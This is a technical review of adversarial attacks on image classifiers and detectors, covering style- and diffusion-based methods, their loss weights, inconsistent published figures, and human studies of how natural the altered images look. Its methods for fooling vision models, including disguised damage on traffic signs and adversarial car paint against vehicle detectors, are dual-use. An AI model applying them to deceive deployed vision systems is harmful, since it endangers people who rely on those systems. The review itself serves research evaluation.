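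Guo and colleagues' two-page paper gives confidences for four such images but no success rate. It also reports scores from programs that predict how people rate photographs. On one scale from 0 to 10, the altered images scored 4.78, unaltered photographs 5.37, and two earlier physical attacks 2.97 and 3.73. The comparison doesn't include AdvCam, the most similar attack.

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, document their method, Diff-PGD, much more fully. They consider AdvCam's adversarial and style losses hard to balance, so they separate the two tasks:

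1. Give the masked region the style of a reference image by minimising a Gram loss, without involving the classifier.
2. Add a little noise to the stylised image and let the diffusion model remove it.
3. Submit the cleaned image to the classifier and work backwards through both networks to find how each pixel of the uncleaned image affects the classifier's loss. Take a PGD step that raises this loss.
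4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

A pattern that the diffusion model would remove as noise doesn't help the attack, so the optimiser tends to keep changes that survive the cleaning. Step 3 limits these changes to a pixel budget, but measures it from the stylised image, as in StyleFool. The process produces an uncleaned image, which stays within the budget, and a cleaned one, which looks more natural but may exceed it.

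Xue and colleagues tested their attack without style transfer on 250 ImageNet photographs and report a high success rate after more than five steps. They also tested the images on a ResNet-50 protected by a diffusion model that cleans its inputs. The attack succeeded 72% of the time with cleaned images and 88% with uncleaned ones, compared with 35% for ordinary PGD. For style attacks, they show only selected images, in which AdvCam's results have more visible artefacts. The evidence that separating the tasks makes style attacks more stable is therefore visual.

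Other diffusion attacks do not use a style reference. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) runs the sampling process in reverse to convert a photograph into Stable Diffusion's latent representation, alters it to mislead a classifier, and regenerates the image. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), an additional term preserves the model's self-attention maps to protect the photograph's structure. *NatADiff* (2025) has no source photograph to restyle and can generate any image that fools the surrogate model.

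### Putting the attack into the prompt

*Diffusion Attack* uses its diffusion model only before the attack begins, whereas *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses one during the optimisation. *CNCA* attacks a vehicle detector, so its results aren't comparable with success rates on classifiers, but the mechanism would also suit an attack on a classifier.

Stable Diffusion converts a prompt such as "yellow black graffiti" into a list of numbers. Lyu and colleagues append a second list, the adversarial feature, and the model generates a paint pattern from both. A renderer wraps the pattern around a 3D car and places the car in a street scene. The attack uses the detector's gradient to update the adversarial feature while keeping the prompt fixed, and clips every entry of the feature to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ after each step.

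In the next table, average precision measures how well the detector finds the car, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Average precision was 0.712 for ordinary paint.

| Clipping threshold $\tau$ | Average precision | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| No limit | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Tight clipping keeps the pattern natural, but the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of visual change. Naturalness barely falls between 0.5 and 1, then drops sharply by 1.5. Raising the threshold above 0.5 also weakens the attack, although Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off between naturalness and strength. The table covers only one prompt, and they have to tune the threshold by hand for each new one.

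### What the attacker fixes in advance

| Attack | Fixed before the attack | What the optimiser changes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Space Attack, augmentation | Range for the channel statistics | A factor for each mean and standard deviation |
| Feature Space Attack, interpolation | Prototype images | The weights for mixing their statistics |
| *Adversarial Wear and Tear* | Type of damage, through the training photographs | The damage code |
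| *Diffusion Attack* | Text prompt, which produces a reference image | Pixels |
| Diff-PGD | Reference image and region | Pixels, guided by the diffusion model |
| *CNCA* | Text prompt and clipping threshold | The feature added to the prompt |

Limiting the style change to a range of statistics is the easiest method to reproduce and needs no artistic choice, but it doesn't let the attacker specify an effect such as snow or a stain. A reference image does, but someone has to find a suitable one for each scene. A prompt removes the need for a reference image but gives the attacker less control over the exact pattern.

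Limiting the optimiser to a damage type gives it the least freedom over the kind of change it makes, which helps every result look plausible on a sign. This approach also takes the most preparation and is the least flexible. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* models damage to objects made of a single material, so a cracked phone or a muddy animal would need new photographs and a newly trained generator.

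## How do the loss weights trade attack strength against appearance?

An attacker who optimises several losses at once must choose a weight for each. In AdvCam the main setting is $\lambda$, the weight on the adversarial loss. Duan and colleagues describe a trade-off between stealth and adversarial strength, and they adjust $\lambda$ while keeping the other weights constant. Whether there is a trade-off, and how steep it is, depends on the reference image.

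In tAdv's main setting, the reference is a photograph of the target class. Umbrella texture may itself make the classifier more likely to label a backpack as an umbrella, so the texture loss can help the attack, and the main drawback of adding more texture is that people can see it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022) also minimises the style loss between the altered image and images of the target class.

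Nothing about AdvCam's stains suggests "barbershop", so making the pattern more stain-like can undo the very changes that fool the classifier.

### When the two losses agree and when they conflict

Let $d_s$ be the direction in which the style loss falls fastest and $d_a$ the direction in which the adversarial loss falls fastest. These are the negative gradients of the two losses. Leaving the other terms aside, the optimiser takes a small step of size $\eta$ along $d_s+\lambda d_a$, which lowers the losses by approximately

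$$\text{style: }\eta\left(|d_s|^2+\lambda\, d_s\cdot d_a\right),\qquad \text{adversarial: }\eta\left(d_s\cdot d_a+\lambda|d_a|^2\right).$$

The product $d_s\cdot d_a$ is positive when the two losses fall under similar pixel changes and negative when they fall under opposing ones. Suppose a picture has only two pixels and $d_s=(4,0)$. The table compares the adversarial direction $(1,1)$, which makes the product positive, with $(-1,1)$, which makes it negative. Each entry is the fall in the loss divided by $\eta$, so a negative entry means the loss rises.

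| $\lambda$ | Agree: style | Agree: adversarial | Conflict: style | Conflict: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 16 | −4 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 28 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 36 | 14 | −4 | 6 |

When the directions agree, the adversarial loss falls even with $\lambda=0$, and raising $\lambda$ makes both losses fall faster. When they conflict, the adversarial loss falls only if $\lambda$ is above 2, and the disguise improves only if $\lambda$ is below 4. The range of $\lambda$ that improves both depends on the photograph and the reference, and is sometimes very narrow.

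The table covers a single step. If the optimiser ran all the way to the lowest possible total, a higher $\lambda$ could never make the adversarial loss worse or the other losses better. Write $A$ for the adversarial loss and $S$ for the sum of the others, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the best images at weights $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$. Each image is the best at its own weight, so

$$S(x_1)+\lambda_1A(x_1)\le S(x_2)+\lambda_1A(x_2),$$
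$$S(x_2)+\lambda_2A(x_2)\le S(x_1)+\lambda_2A(x_1).$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling $S$ leaves $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\left(A(x_2)-A(x_1)\right)\le 0$, so $A(x_2)\le A(x_1)$. The first line then gives $S(x_2)\ge S(x_1)$.

This guarantee applies to the losses, which only approximate what the attacker wants. AdvCam's targeted loss can fall while the classifier predicts a class that is neither the original nor the target, and a small Gram distance doesn't ensure a natural-looking image. The guarantee also doesn't cover tAdv, which stops after 14 or 42 steps, well before it reaches the minimum.

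### What the content loss protects and what it costs

The content loss preserves the objects in the victim image and their arrangement, which the style loss largely ignores. If the search starts from a copy of the victim image, the content loss and its gradient are both zero at first. As the pixel values change, the gradient begins to pull them back, and the pull generally gets stronger as the deep features move further from their original values.

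The content loss preserves deep features, and classification also depends largely on these features. The content loss therefore tends to oppose the adversarial loss, probably most strongly when the feature extractor and the target model have the same architecture. The attacker has to raise $\lambda$ or accept a lower success rate.

Nobody seems to have measured how much attack strength AdvCam loses in exchange for better appearance. Duan and colleagues compared the image losses at $\lambda=2000$ by showing three groups of example pictures, but they did not report success rates for this comparison.

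### tAdv's texture and adversarial weights

Bhattad and colleagues varied tAdv's texture weight $\alpha$ and adversarial weight $\beta$ on ResNet-50, using the nearest image of the target class as the reference. The table gives the targeted success rate for each combination. Their main setting is $\alpha=250$ and $\beta=10^{-3}$.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=10^{-4}$ | $\beta=10^{-3}$ | $\beta=10^{-2}$ |
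|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25.00% | 99.88% | 97.99% | 96.26% |
| 500 | 99.61% | 99.61% | 99.27% | 95.42% |
| 750 | 98.55% | 98.55% | 99.66% | 96.32% |
| 1000 | 95.92% | 95.92% | 99.50% | 96.59% |

A higher adversarial weight doesn't reliably make the attack stronger. Raising $\beta$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ lowers the success rate at every texture weight, by 1.7 to 3.9 percentage points. This may be because the run is short, since a large classifier gradient could cause poor early steps that can't be corrected before the run ends. The large gradient could also suppress target-class texture that would have helped the attack.

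The $\beta=0$ column has no adversarial loss, so it should show the effect of texture alone. At $\alpha=250$, ResNet-50 gave the chosen class for one photograph in four, although the optimiser never used the classifier. At $\alpha=500$, the rate was 99.61%. If that figure is right, the texture of a similar umbrella photograph is nearly always enough to make ResNet-50 classify a backpack as an umbrella, and the classifier's gradients are almost redundant. The figure would also provide the evidence for reliance on texture that tAdv's results with random references do not.

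The first reason to doubt it is that the columns for $\beta=0$ and $\beta=10^{-4}$ are identical to two decimal places wherever $\alpha$ is 500 or more. At $\alpha=250$, raising $\beta$ from 0 to $10^{-4}$ increases success by almost 75 points. Doubling $\alpha$ only halves the relative weight of the adversarial loss, from $4\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, and it is hard to see why this would remove its effect entirely. The version published at ICLR prints the same figures without explanation, and they may contain a copying error.

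Second, when $\beta=0$ the objective is just $\alpha L_{\text{texture}}$, so $\alpha$ has no other term to trade against. Increasing it doesn't move the minimum. In plain gradient descent, a larger $\alpha$ would act as a larger step size. But L-BFGS sets its steps by comparing the gradient with how fast the gradient changes, so $\alpha$ cancels out after the first step. A jump from 25% to 99.61% would therefore have to come from the first step or from some detail of the program, such as a fixed stopping threshold.

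The table doesn't show how much of tAdv's success comes from texture alone, and it could be a quarter or nearly all of it.

The texture weight affects how much the picture changes, but less than the number of steps does. The next table shows average pixel changes from Bhattad and colleagues, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and the $L_2$ distance normalised for image size.

| $\alpha$ | Steps | $L_2$ change | Largest change to a pixel |
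|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14 | 0.041 | 0.198 |
| 1000 | 14 | 0.056 | 0.237 |
| 250 | 42 | 0.061 | 0.258 |
| 1000 | 42 | 0.080 | 0.315 |

Quadrupling the texture weight increases the $L_2$ change by 37%, while tripling the number of steps increases it by 49%. People's ratings of the images fell only slightly across these settings. The choice of reference also affects how visible the extra texture is. Bhattad and colleagues judge that images made with the nearest reference still look photorealistic at $\alpha=1000$, whereas those made with random references, or with random images of the target class, gain more artefacts as $\alpha$ rises.

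### AdvCam's adversarial weight and region size

Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam's settings on 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 categories. They varied $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 and the side length of the square region from 40 to 120 pixels, and chose the style, location and target class at random.

Increasing $\lambda$ with the region fixed raised the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region with $\lambda$ fixed raised it by up to 40%. These figures are presumably percentage points, and they are the largest gains, not typical ones. The standard errors were at most 1.13%, so chance can't explain gains this large. Untargeted attacks succeeded much more easily than targeted ones.

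The region's size makes more difference than the weight $\lambda$, although the largest region has nine times the area of the smallest and the largest $\lambda$ is ten times the smallest. Raising $\lambda$ only changes how the optimiser uses the pixels in the region, while enlarging the region gives it more pixels to use. But a larger stain is more conspicuous, so enlarging the region also trades appearance for attack strength.

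Duan and colleagues' test measured attack strength, but they don't report how the appearance changed as $\lambda$ rose. They chose the range for $\lambda$ because their experiments had found examples there that were both strong and stealthy. They didn't include $\lambda=0$, so the test has no baseline for stylisation without the attack.

In a separate targeted test on 150 photographs, Duan and colleagues used a second photograph from the same category as the photograph under attack for the style image. For example, a backpack took its style from another backpack while the adversarial loss pushed the classifier towards "water jug". The losses conflict nearly as much as possible in this setup, because the style loss supports the true class. For each photograph, they raised $\lambda$ in steps of 1,000 until the attack succeeded or $\lambda$ reached 10,000. The attack succeeded on 122 of the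 150 photographs, or 81%.

Raising $\lambda$ step by step avoids using more adversarial weight than a photograph needs. It also gives the attack up to ten tries, so its success rate isn't comparable with one from a single fixed $\lambda$.

### Edge and smoothness losses in AdvST and STAR

AdvST, an attack from 2023, uses four image losses instead of AdvCam's three. With the adversarial loss, its total has the form

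$$L=w_cL_{\text{content}}+w_sL_{\text{style}}+w_eL_{\text{edge}}+w_mL_{\text{smooth}}+\lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The edge loss applies a Laplacian filter to the original and altered images and penalises the difference between the two outputs. The filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, giving values near zero in flat areas and large values along outlines. The penalty protects object contours, which can shift or soften when only deep content features are matched.

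The edge loss also offsets a weakness of the smoothness loss, which in this version adds up squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this form washes pictures out. Blurring an outline from the original photograph increases the edge loss.

*STAR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses these losses. Its main addition is a search for adversarial images that keep working under small changes, which is meant to help the attack fool other models. STAR is untargeted, and its style references are ten paintings whose subjects don't overlap with those of the photographs. These paintings don't favor any particular wrong class, but any style that weakens the evidence for the true class helps an untargeted attack. Reducing the style loss can therefore also reduce the adversarial loss in STAR, as it can in tAdv.

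For STAR, Luo and colleagues set the weights to 100 for content, 1,000 for style, 5 for edges, 5 for smoothness and 1,000 for the adversarial loss. These weights don't show the losses' relative importance, because the losses are on different scales. A Gram distance summed over several layers may be thousands of times larger or smaller than a sum of pixel differences. The printed formulas also include $\lambda$ twice, once in the total and once inside the adversarial loss, which taken literally would turn a weight of 1,000 into 1,000,000. As printed, the formulas minimise the classifier's loss on the true class, which would make the classifier more accurate. Anyone reimplementing STAR has to correct the sign and decide which $\lambda$ to keep.

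Luo and colleagues chose the style and adversarial weights by trying eight values of each, from 1 to 5,000, in all 64 combinations. The colour scales of their charts are marked from 60% to 100% for attack success and from 0.60 to 0.75 for structural similarity to the original image, so similarity changed fairly little even though each weight varied by a factor of 5,000.

A limit on pixel changes may be the reason. STAR's settings cap the change to any pixel at 16 brightness steps out of 255, though another passage suggests that the cap applies only to some of the results. Where it applies, STAR cannot alter the photograph as much as AdvCam or tAdv can, whatever the weights.

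### What happens when STAR loses one of its terms

Luo and colleagues also removed individual losses. In the next table, LPIPS is the distance between the deep features of the original and altered images, so a lower value means the images are more similar. NIMA is a neural network's prediction of how highly people would rate the image.

| Version | Attack success | Structural similarity | LPIPS | NIMA |
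|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 5.98 |
| No edge loss | 73% | 0.79 | 0.24 | 5.10 |
| No style loss | 72% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 5.16 |
| No adversarial loss | 85% | 0.51 | 0.45 | 5.00 |

The last row suggests that stylisation alone causes an error on 85% of the photographs, but the paper's text gives 71% for the same case. The lower figure fits better with the abstract, which reports a fall of 28% when the search for transferable examples is removed (99 minus 71 is 28). But if Luo and colleagues removed only the search and kept an ordinary adversarial loss, neither figure measures the effect of stylisation alone.

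The quality scores also differ. The abstract reports a structural similarity of 0.73 and an LPIPS of 0.24 for the complete attack, while the table reports 0.83 and 0.17. The chart of the 64 weight combinations fits the abstract better, because its scale is marked up to 0.75.

If the table is right, removing the adversarial loss makes the pictures less like the originals, which is the reverse of the expected trade-off. Without that loss, the style loss may have more influence and change more of the photograph. Luo and colleagues may also have removed the pixel cap along with the adversarial loss. The drop to 72% without the style loss is also surprising, since an untargeted attack that uses the classifier's gradients normally succeeds almost every time without any style component. The drop would make more sense if the rates were averages over other models, but the table doesn't name the models.

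The ablation never removes the content or smoothness loss, so it can't show how much either one weakens the attack. The inconsistencies make it weak evidence even for the losses it does test.

### Errors from style alone

In *Cats to crazy quilts*, Prabhu (2018) had already found that style transfer can cause many errors without an adversarial loss. He described the work as a way to question how image classifiers define a correct label, not as a new attack. Xu and colleagues cite a related paper, *Art-attack!*, by Prabhu and John Whaley.

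Prabhu used a ready-made style-transfer network to apply the style of one texture image to 200 random photographs of cats. The network's interpolation weight runs from 0 for the original photograph to 1 for the full style, and Prabhu set it to 0.125 so that the pictures would still look like cats. IBM's Watson Visual Recognition, a commercial service, misclassified 195 of the 200 pictures, or 97.5%. Its most common answers, "crazy quilt", "camouflage", "mosaic" and "patchwork", accounted for more than half of the pictures.

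In one example, Watson recognised a cat with at least 0.97 confidence at interpolation weights up to 0.1. At 0.15, its top labels were "cellophane", "moth" and "invertebrate", although the pictures at 0.1 and 0.15 looked almost the same.

The error rate applies to one texture and one classifier. Prabhu chose the texture partly on a hunch that it would cause errors and partly because a trained model for it was available, so a typical texture might cause fewer errors. He doesn't report how many of the unaltered cat photographs Watson classified correctly, though it probably got few wrong.

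The wrong labels are at least as informative as the error rate. Watson returns general tags for scenes, colours and objects rather than choosing from a list of animals, and "patchwork" fairly describes the texture that Prabhu added. Prabhu asks whether a cat rendered in an artistic style should still count as a "cat". *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* similarly observes that misclassification is to be expected when an altered picture is too different from real inputs.

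### Measuring the stylisation baseline

Prabhu's pictures would look like a successful untargeted attack, even though nobody had optimised them against Watson. Every paper on a style attack therefore needs to report a stylisation baseline.

The baseline success rate, from stylisation alone, depends on the attack's goal and the reference image. In Cao and colleagues' video tests, stylisation alone succeeded far more often in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones. For a targeted attack with an unrelated reference, such as a stain, the baseline is probably close to zero. It can be much higher when the reference comes from the target class, as even the lowest figure in tAdv's table shows.

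A researcher can measure how often the changed images would meet the attack's goal without the adversarial loss by setting the adversarial weight to zero and keeping the photographs, references, other losses and number of steps the same. The count should include only photographs that the classifier gets right before any change, and it should use the attack's own definition of success. If the attack has to produce the label "umbrella", only images classified as "umbrella" should count, not all errors.

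*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2023) reports that accuracy fell on stylised copies of photographs in tests on six networks. The method uses these copies to compute better gradients for an ordinary pixel attack, so it needs the classifier to recognise them. The remedy was to retrain the style-transfer network until several classifiers recognised its output, and to mix each copy with the original photograph. The baseline therefore depends on the style-transfer program as well as the classifier, and a figure from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another.

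The choice of references also matters, since a researcher could make the adversarial loss look more effective by picking styles that cause few errors by themselves. Choosing references at random avoids this. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN to stylise every ImageNet photograph once, each with a randomly chosen painting. An attack that uses stains or snow could likewise draw its references at random from a fixed collection.

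A baseline of stylisation alone also helps show how much the adversarial loss contributes. Suppose stylisation alone fools a classifier on 85% of photographs and the complete attack fools it on 99%. The adversarial loss then adds 14 percentage points. If the complete attack succeeds on every photograph where stylisation alone does, the adversarial loss is effective on 14 of the remaining 15 photographs in every hundred, but the 99% success rate still mostly reflects the classifier's weakness to style.

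Setting $\lambda$ to zero isn't always a fair comparison, because the style loss alone may change the picture more than the complete attack does. This seems to happen in STAR's table, where structural similarity is 0.51 without the adversarial loss and 0.83 with it. A second baseline should therefore stop the stylisation once the picture has changed as much as in the complete attack. If the complete attack still causes many more errors, the adversarial loss is making the same amount of visible change more effective.

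## Do people find the altered images natural?

Texture and style attacks don't limit how much each pixel can change, so only human viewers can confirm that the results look natural. "Natural" can refer to three separate goals: people don't notice the change, the image looks plausible even if they do (like a street sign with a visible stain), and people still assign the image to its original class.

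Looking plausible and keeping the original object recognizable are separate goals, and an image can meet only one of them. People can still name a street sign repainted as a Cubist collage, even though the image is implausible. An ordinary photograph of an umbrella is plausible, but an attacker who has to preserve a backpack can't use it.

### Choosing the more realistic of two images

Bhattad and colleagues tested tAdv with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw an altered image and an unaltered one together for three seconds, then picked the one that looked more realistic. An attack's score is the share of trials in which workers chose the altered image, so 0.5 means no preference. Each attack had 600 pairs, made from 200 altered images, and at least ten workers judged each pair.

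The study also covered two attacks that keep pixel changes small. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to PGD, keeps the change to each pixel within a set limit. Bhattad and colleagues then raised BIM's limit until its largest pixel changes were comparable to tAdv's.

| Attack | Largest pixel change | $L_2$ change | Score |
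|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| BIM | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| BIM, relaxed | 0.210 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| BIM, relaxed further | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
| tAdv, texture weight 250, 14 steps | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.433 |
| tAdv, texture weight 1000, 42 steps | 0.315 | 0.080 | 0.406 |

Workers did notice some difference between tAdv's images and real ones, although Bhattad and colleagues conclude that they had a hard time telling them apart. The best tAdv score was 0.433, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. With ten judgements on each of 600 pairs, the standard error is about 0.0065 if the 6,000 judgements were independent, which puts that score about ten standard errors below chance.

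However, workers don't often notice the alteration. If a worker either spots the altered image or guesses at random, a score of 0.433 would mean that workers spotted it in about 13% of trials, since $1-2\times0.433=0.134$. By the same calculation, they spotted it in 19% of trials for the strongest tAdv setting and 34% for the most relaxed BIM.

The judgements weren't fully independent, because the same workers and photographs appeared repeatedly. The subject of the photograph also affected workers' choices. They chose BIM's altered photographs of mergansers, a kind of duck, 75% of the time, but its photocopiers only 27% of the time. A nearly invisible change can't make a duck look much more real than it does in the original, so the pairs probably combined different photographs, with workers partly judging which subject looked more realistic. If so, workers had no original to compare with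 the altered image, and the study measured how plausible the images looked more than whether the changes went unnoticed.

Every attack used the same 200 photographs, so unpopular subjects don't explain tAdv's lower score. With 42 steps and a texture weight of 250, tAdv scored below ordinary BIM in nine of the ten classes. The exception was umbrellas, where tAdv scored 0.40 and BIM scored 0.39.

tAdv's images do look better than those of the relaxed pixel attack, but the comparison isn't quite even. Bhattad and colleagues matched the two on the largest change to any pixel. By $L_2$ distance, relaxed BIM changed the photographs one and a half to three times as much as tAdv did, which may account for part of the difference.

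Bhattad and colleagues describe the drop from 0.433 to 0.406 as not significant. But if the judgements were independent, the drop would be about three standard errors, so adding more texture probably makes the images less convincing.

### Judging one image at a time

Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam on the same website with a different task. They showed 130 people one image at a time, in random order, and asked whether each was "natural and realistic". This tests whether the images look plausible, which is the goal of AdvCam's disguises. The images came from AdvCam, from PGD limited to 16 brightness steps, and from Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch.

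All three attacks started from the same 150 photographs, and Duan and colleagues removed the images that failed to fool the classifier. The table's last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of images that people called natural. It is an estimate of how often an attempt both fools the classifier and looks natural to people.

| Attack | Successful images | Called natural | Successful and natural |
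|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 132 | 77.3% ± 1.53 | 68% |
| Adversarial patch | 101 | 19.0% ± 1.68 | 13% |
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% ± 1.53 | 66% |

Duan and colleagues don't define the ± values, but they match the standard errors one would expect if the study's 1,953 judgements were divided in proportion to the number of images. On that reading, the standard error of the difference between AdvCam and PGD is

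$$\sqrt{1.53^2+1.53^2}\approx2.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The observed difference of 3.4 points is about 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.8 to 7.6 points, so the study doesn't show that AdvCam looks more natural than PGD. It does support Duan and colleagues' more modest claim that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD, because the interval extends only 0.8 points in PGD's favor. Both attacks look far more natural than the patch.

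Removing failed images is reasonable, because an attacker wouldn't use them, but it probably raised AdvCam's score. AdvCam failed on 28 photographs even at the highest adversarial weight, and those images may have been among the most heavily altered. The removal also meant that people judged the three attacks on different sets of photographs.

The choice of style images also helped AdvCam, because one from the same class as the attacked image is about the most plausible disguise available. The study does not show how people would judge the stains, snow and logos in AdvCam's best-known examples.

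Duan and colleagues also don't report how often people called unaltered photographs natural. If that rate were 82%, AdvCam's 80.7% would mean its images looked almost as natural as unaltered ones. If it were 98%, the attack would have made about one in six natural-looking images look unnatural.

### Rating damaged traffic signs

In the *Adversarial Wear and Tear* study, 32 people, 17 of whom had a background in computer vision, rated images of traffic signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic) with no time limit. Each person rated ten groups of images, and each group contained a real sign, a sign with generated damage, and signs altered by two earlier attacks, one using a laser beam and the other a shadow.

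| Image | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| Generated damage | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Shadow | 1.66 | 1.03 |

Generated damage clearly looked more realistic than a laser beam or a shadow. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* also says that the generated damage's rating closely matched that of real signs, but its statistical test can't support this. The Friedman test checks whether ratings differ anywhere among the four types of image, so the very small p-value (about $10^{-15}$) could come entirely from the low ratings for lasers and shadows.

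The gap of 0.51 between real signs and generated damage could be due to chance, depending on the unit of analysis. The gap would be about five standard errors if all 320 ratings per image type were independent, but less than two if the standard deviations describe differences between the 32 participants. Because each person rated both kinds of sign, a paired comparison could resolve this uncertainty.

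The protocol describes the comparison image only as a real traffic sign. If those signs were undamaged, people may have rated the altered ones lower just because they looked damaged. A fairer comparison would use signs with real rust and peeling paint. The study didn't include AdvCam, so it doesn't show whether learned damage looks more natural than a copied stain.

### SCOOTER's test for looking real

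In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) set out a standard procedure for such studies. They argue that none of the earlier human evaluations they reviewed gave statistically sound evidence of imperceptibility. Part of the problem is that failing to find a difference between real and altered images doesn't prove that they look alike, because the study may have been too small.

SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test. The starting assumption is that people's ratings of real and altered images differ by more than a set margin, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. Participants rate each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the margin is 0.2 points. To choose this margin, Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments. The average rating of real images varied by up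 to about 0.2 points between groups, so a smaller difference would be hard to tell from chance.

Participants first take a test for colour blindness. They then read about common kinds of editing and must pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Those who pass rate 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, in random order, along with six attention checks. A mixed-effects model accounts for different people rating different images.

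Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours (SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three that use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). 346 people gave 34,600 ratings. A later experiment with 50 more people tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that makes images without access to the target model. The target was a ResNet-50 hardened by adversarial training, and an attack counted as a success if the model predicted any wrong class.

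| Attack | Success rate | Real images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | 0.49 | −0.52 | 1.01 |

None of the seven attacks passed. Even the smallest gap is five times the margin, so a somewhat more lenient threshold wouldn't change the outcome. The two attacks with the smallest gaps also had the lowest success rates.

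Each study needs its own ratings of real images as a baseline. In the experiments with AdvPP, ACA and GA-DMI-FSA, where the altered images were harder to spot, people were also less sure that the real images were real. AdvCam's results lack a rate for clean images, and a rate from another study can't replace it.

SCOOTER didn't test any texture or style attack, so its results don't directly contradict the claims for tAdv or AdvCam. The most similar of the seven attacks it tested is cAdv, the colour attack that Bhattad and colleagues introduced alongside tAdv. In their three-second test, cAdv scored 0.473 with the settings SCOOTER later used, closer to 0.5 than any version of tAdv scored. But in SCOOTER, people rated cAdv's images as almost certainly modified.

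Several differences between the studies could explain this. A hardened classifier forces an attack to make larger changes, which Fazlija and colleagues suggest is one reason for the conspicuous colours. Their participants also had unlimited time, knew what kinds of editing to look for, and had shown they could recognise it. tAdv might do better than cAdv under these conditions, but its score of 0.433 comes from the same quick test that cAdv nearly passed.

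SCOOTER's conditions are stricter than those many attackers would face. Half the images were altered and participants knew to look for editing, whereas a driver passing a stained sign has no particular reason to suspect tampering.

Fazlija and colleagues' formal definition of an adversarial example also requires that people would still give the altered image its original label. Their participants rated only how modified an image looked, and participants in the other three studies did not have to name the object either, so none of this evidence tests whether people would still give the original label. This matters for an attack such as ACA, which Fazlija and colleagues describe as producing entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

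### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Human studies cost money (about £215 per attack for SCOOTER), so many papers report automatic similarity scores instead. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images through small windows at matching positions. For windows $a$ and $b$ with mean brightness $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

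where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factors compare brightness, and the second compare contrast and pattern. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM depends on exact positions, so it shares a weakness of $L_p$ distance. Shifting one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by a pixel leaves each window's mean and standard deviation unchanged but reverses the sign of its covariance with the original, so SSIM falls from 1 to nearly −1.

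LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares images inside a neural network. With $F^l$ for the altered image's features in layer $l$ and $P^l$ for the original's, it is

$$\text{LPIPS}=\sum_l\frac{1}{M_l}\sum_{i,k}\left(v^l_i\left(\hat F^l_{ik}-\hat P^l_{ik}\right)\right)^2.$$

The hats mean that the vector of channel values at each position has been scaled to length 1, and $M_l$ is the number of positions. The weights $v^l_i$ are trained on people's judgements about which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original.

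Apart from the scaling and weights, LPIPS is the content loss of style transfer. It often uses VGG-16, a slightly smaller version of the VGG-19 network that AdvCam and similar attacks use to measure content. An attack that minimises a content loss is therefore partly optimising the score that researchers later use to judge it. It may find visible changes that barely affect these features, and LPIPS would barely register them either.

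LPIPS can overstate how much pixel attacks alter an image, because these attacks change deep features to fool the classifier. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PGD moved the features about as far as Feature Space Attack did, despite making much smaller pixel changes. LPIPS could therefore make a style attack with a content loss look better than it should in a comparison with PGD. The size of this bias is still unknown, but a researcher could check for it by using a feature network unrelated to the one in the attack.

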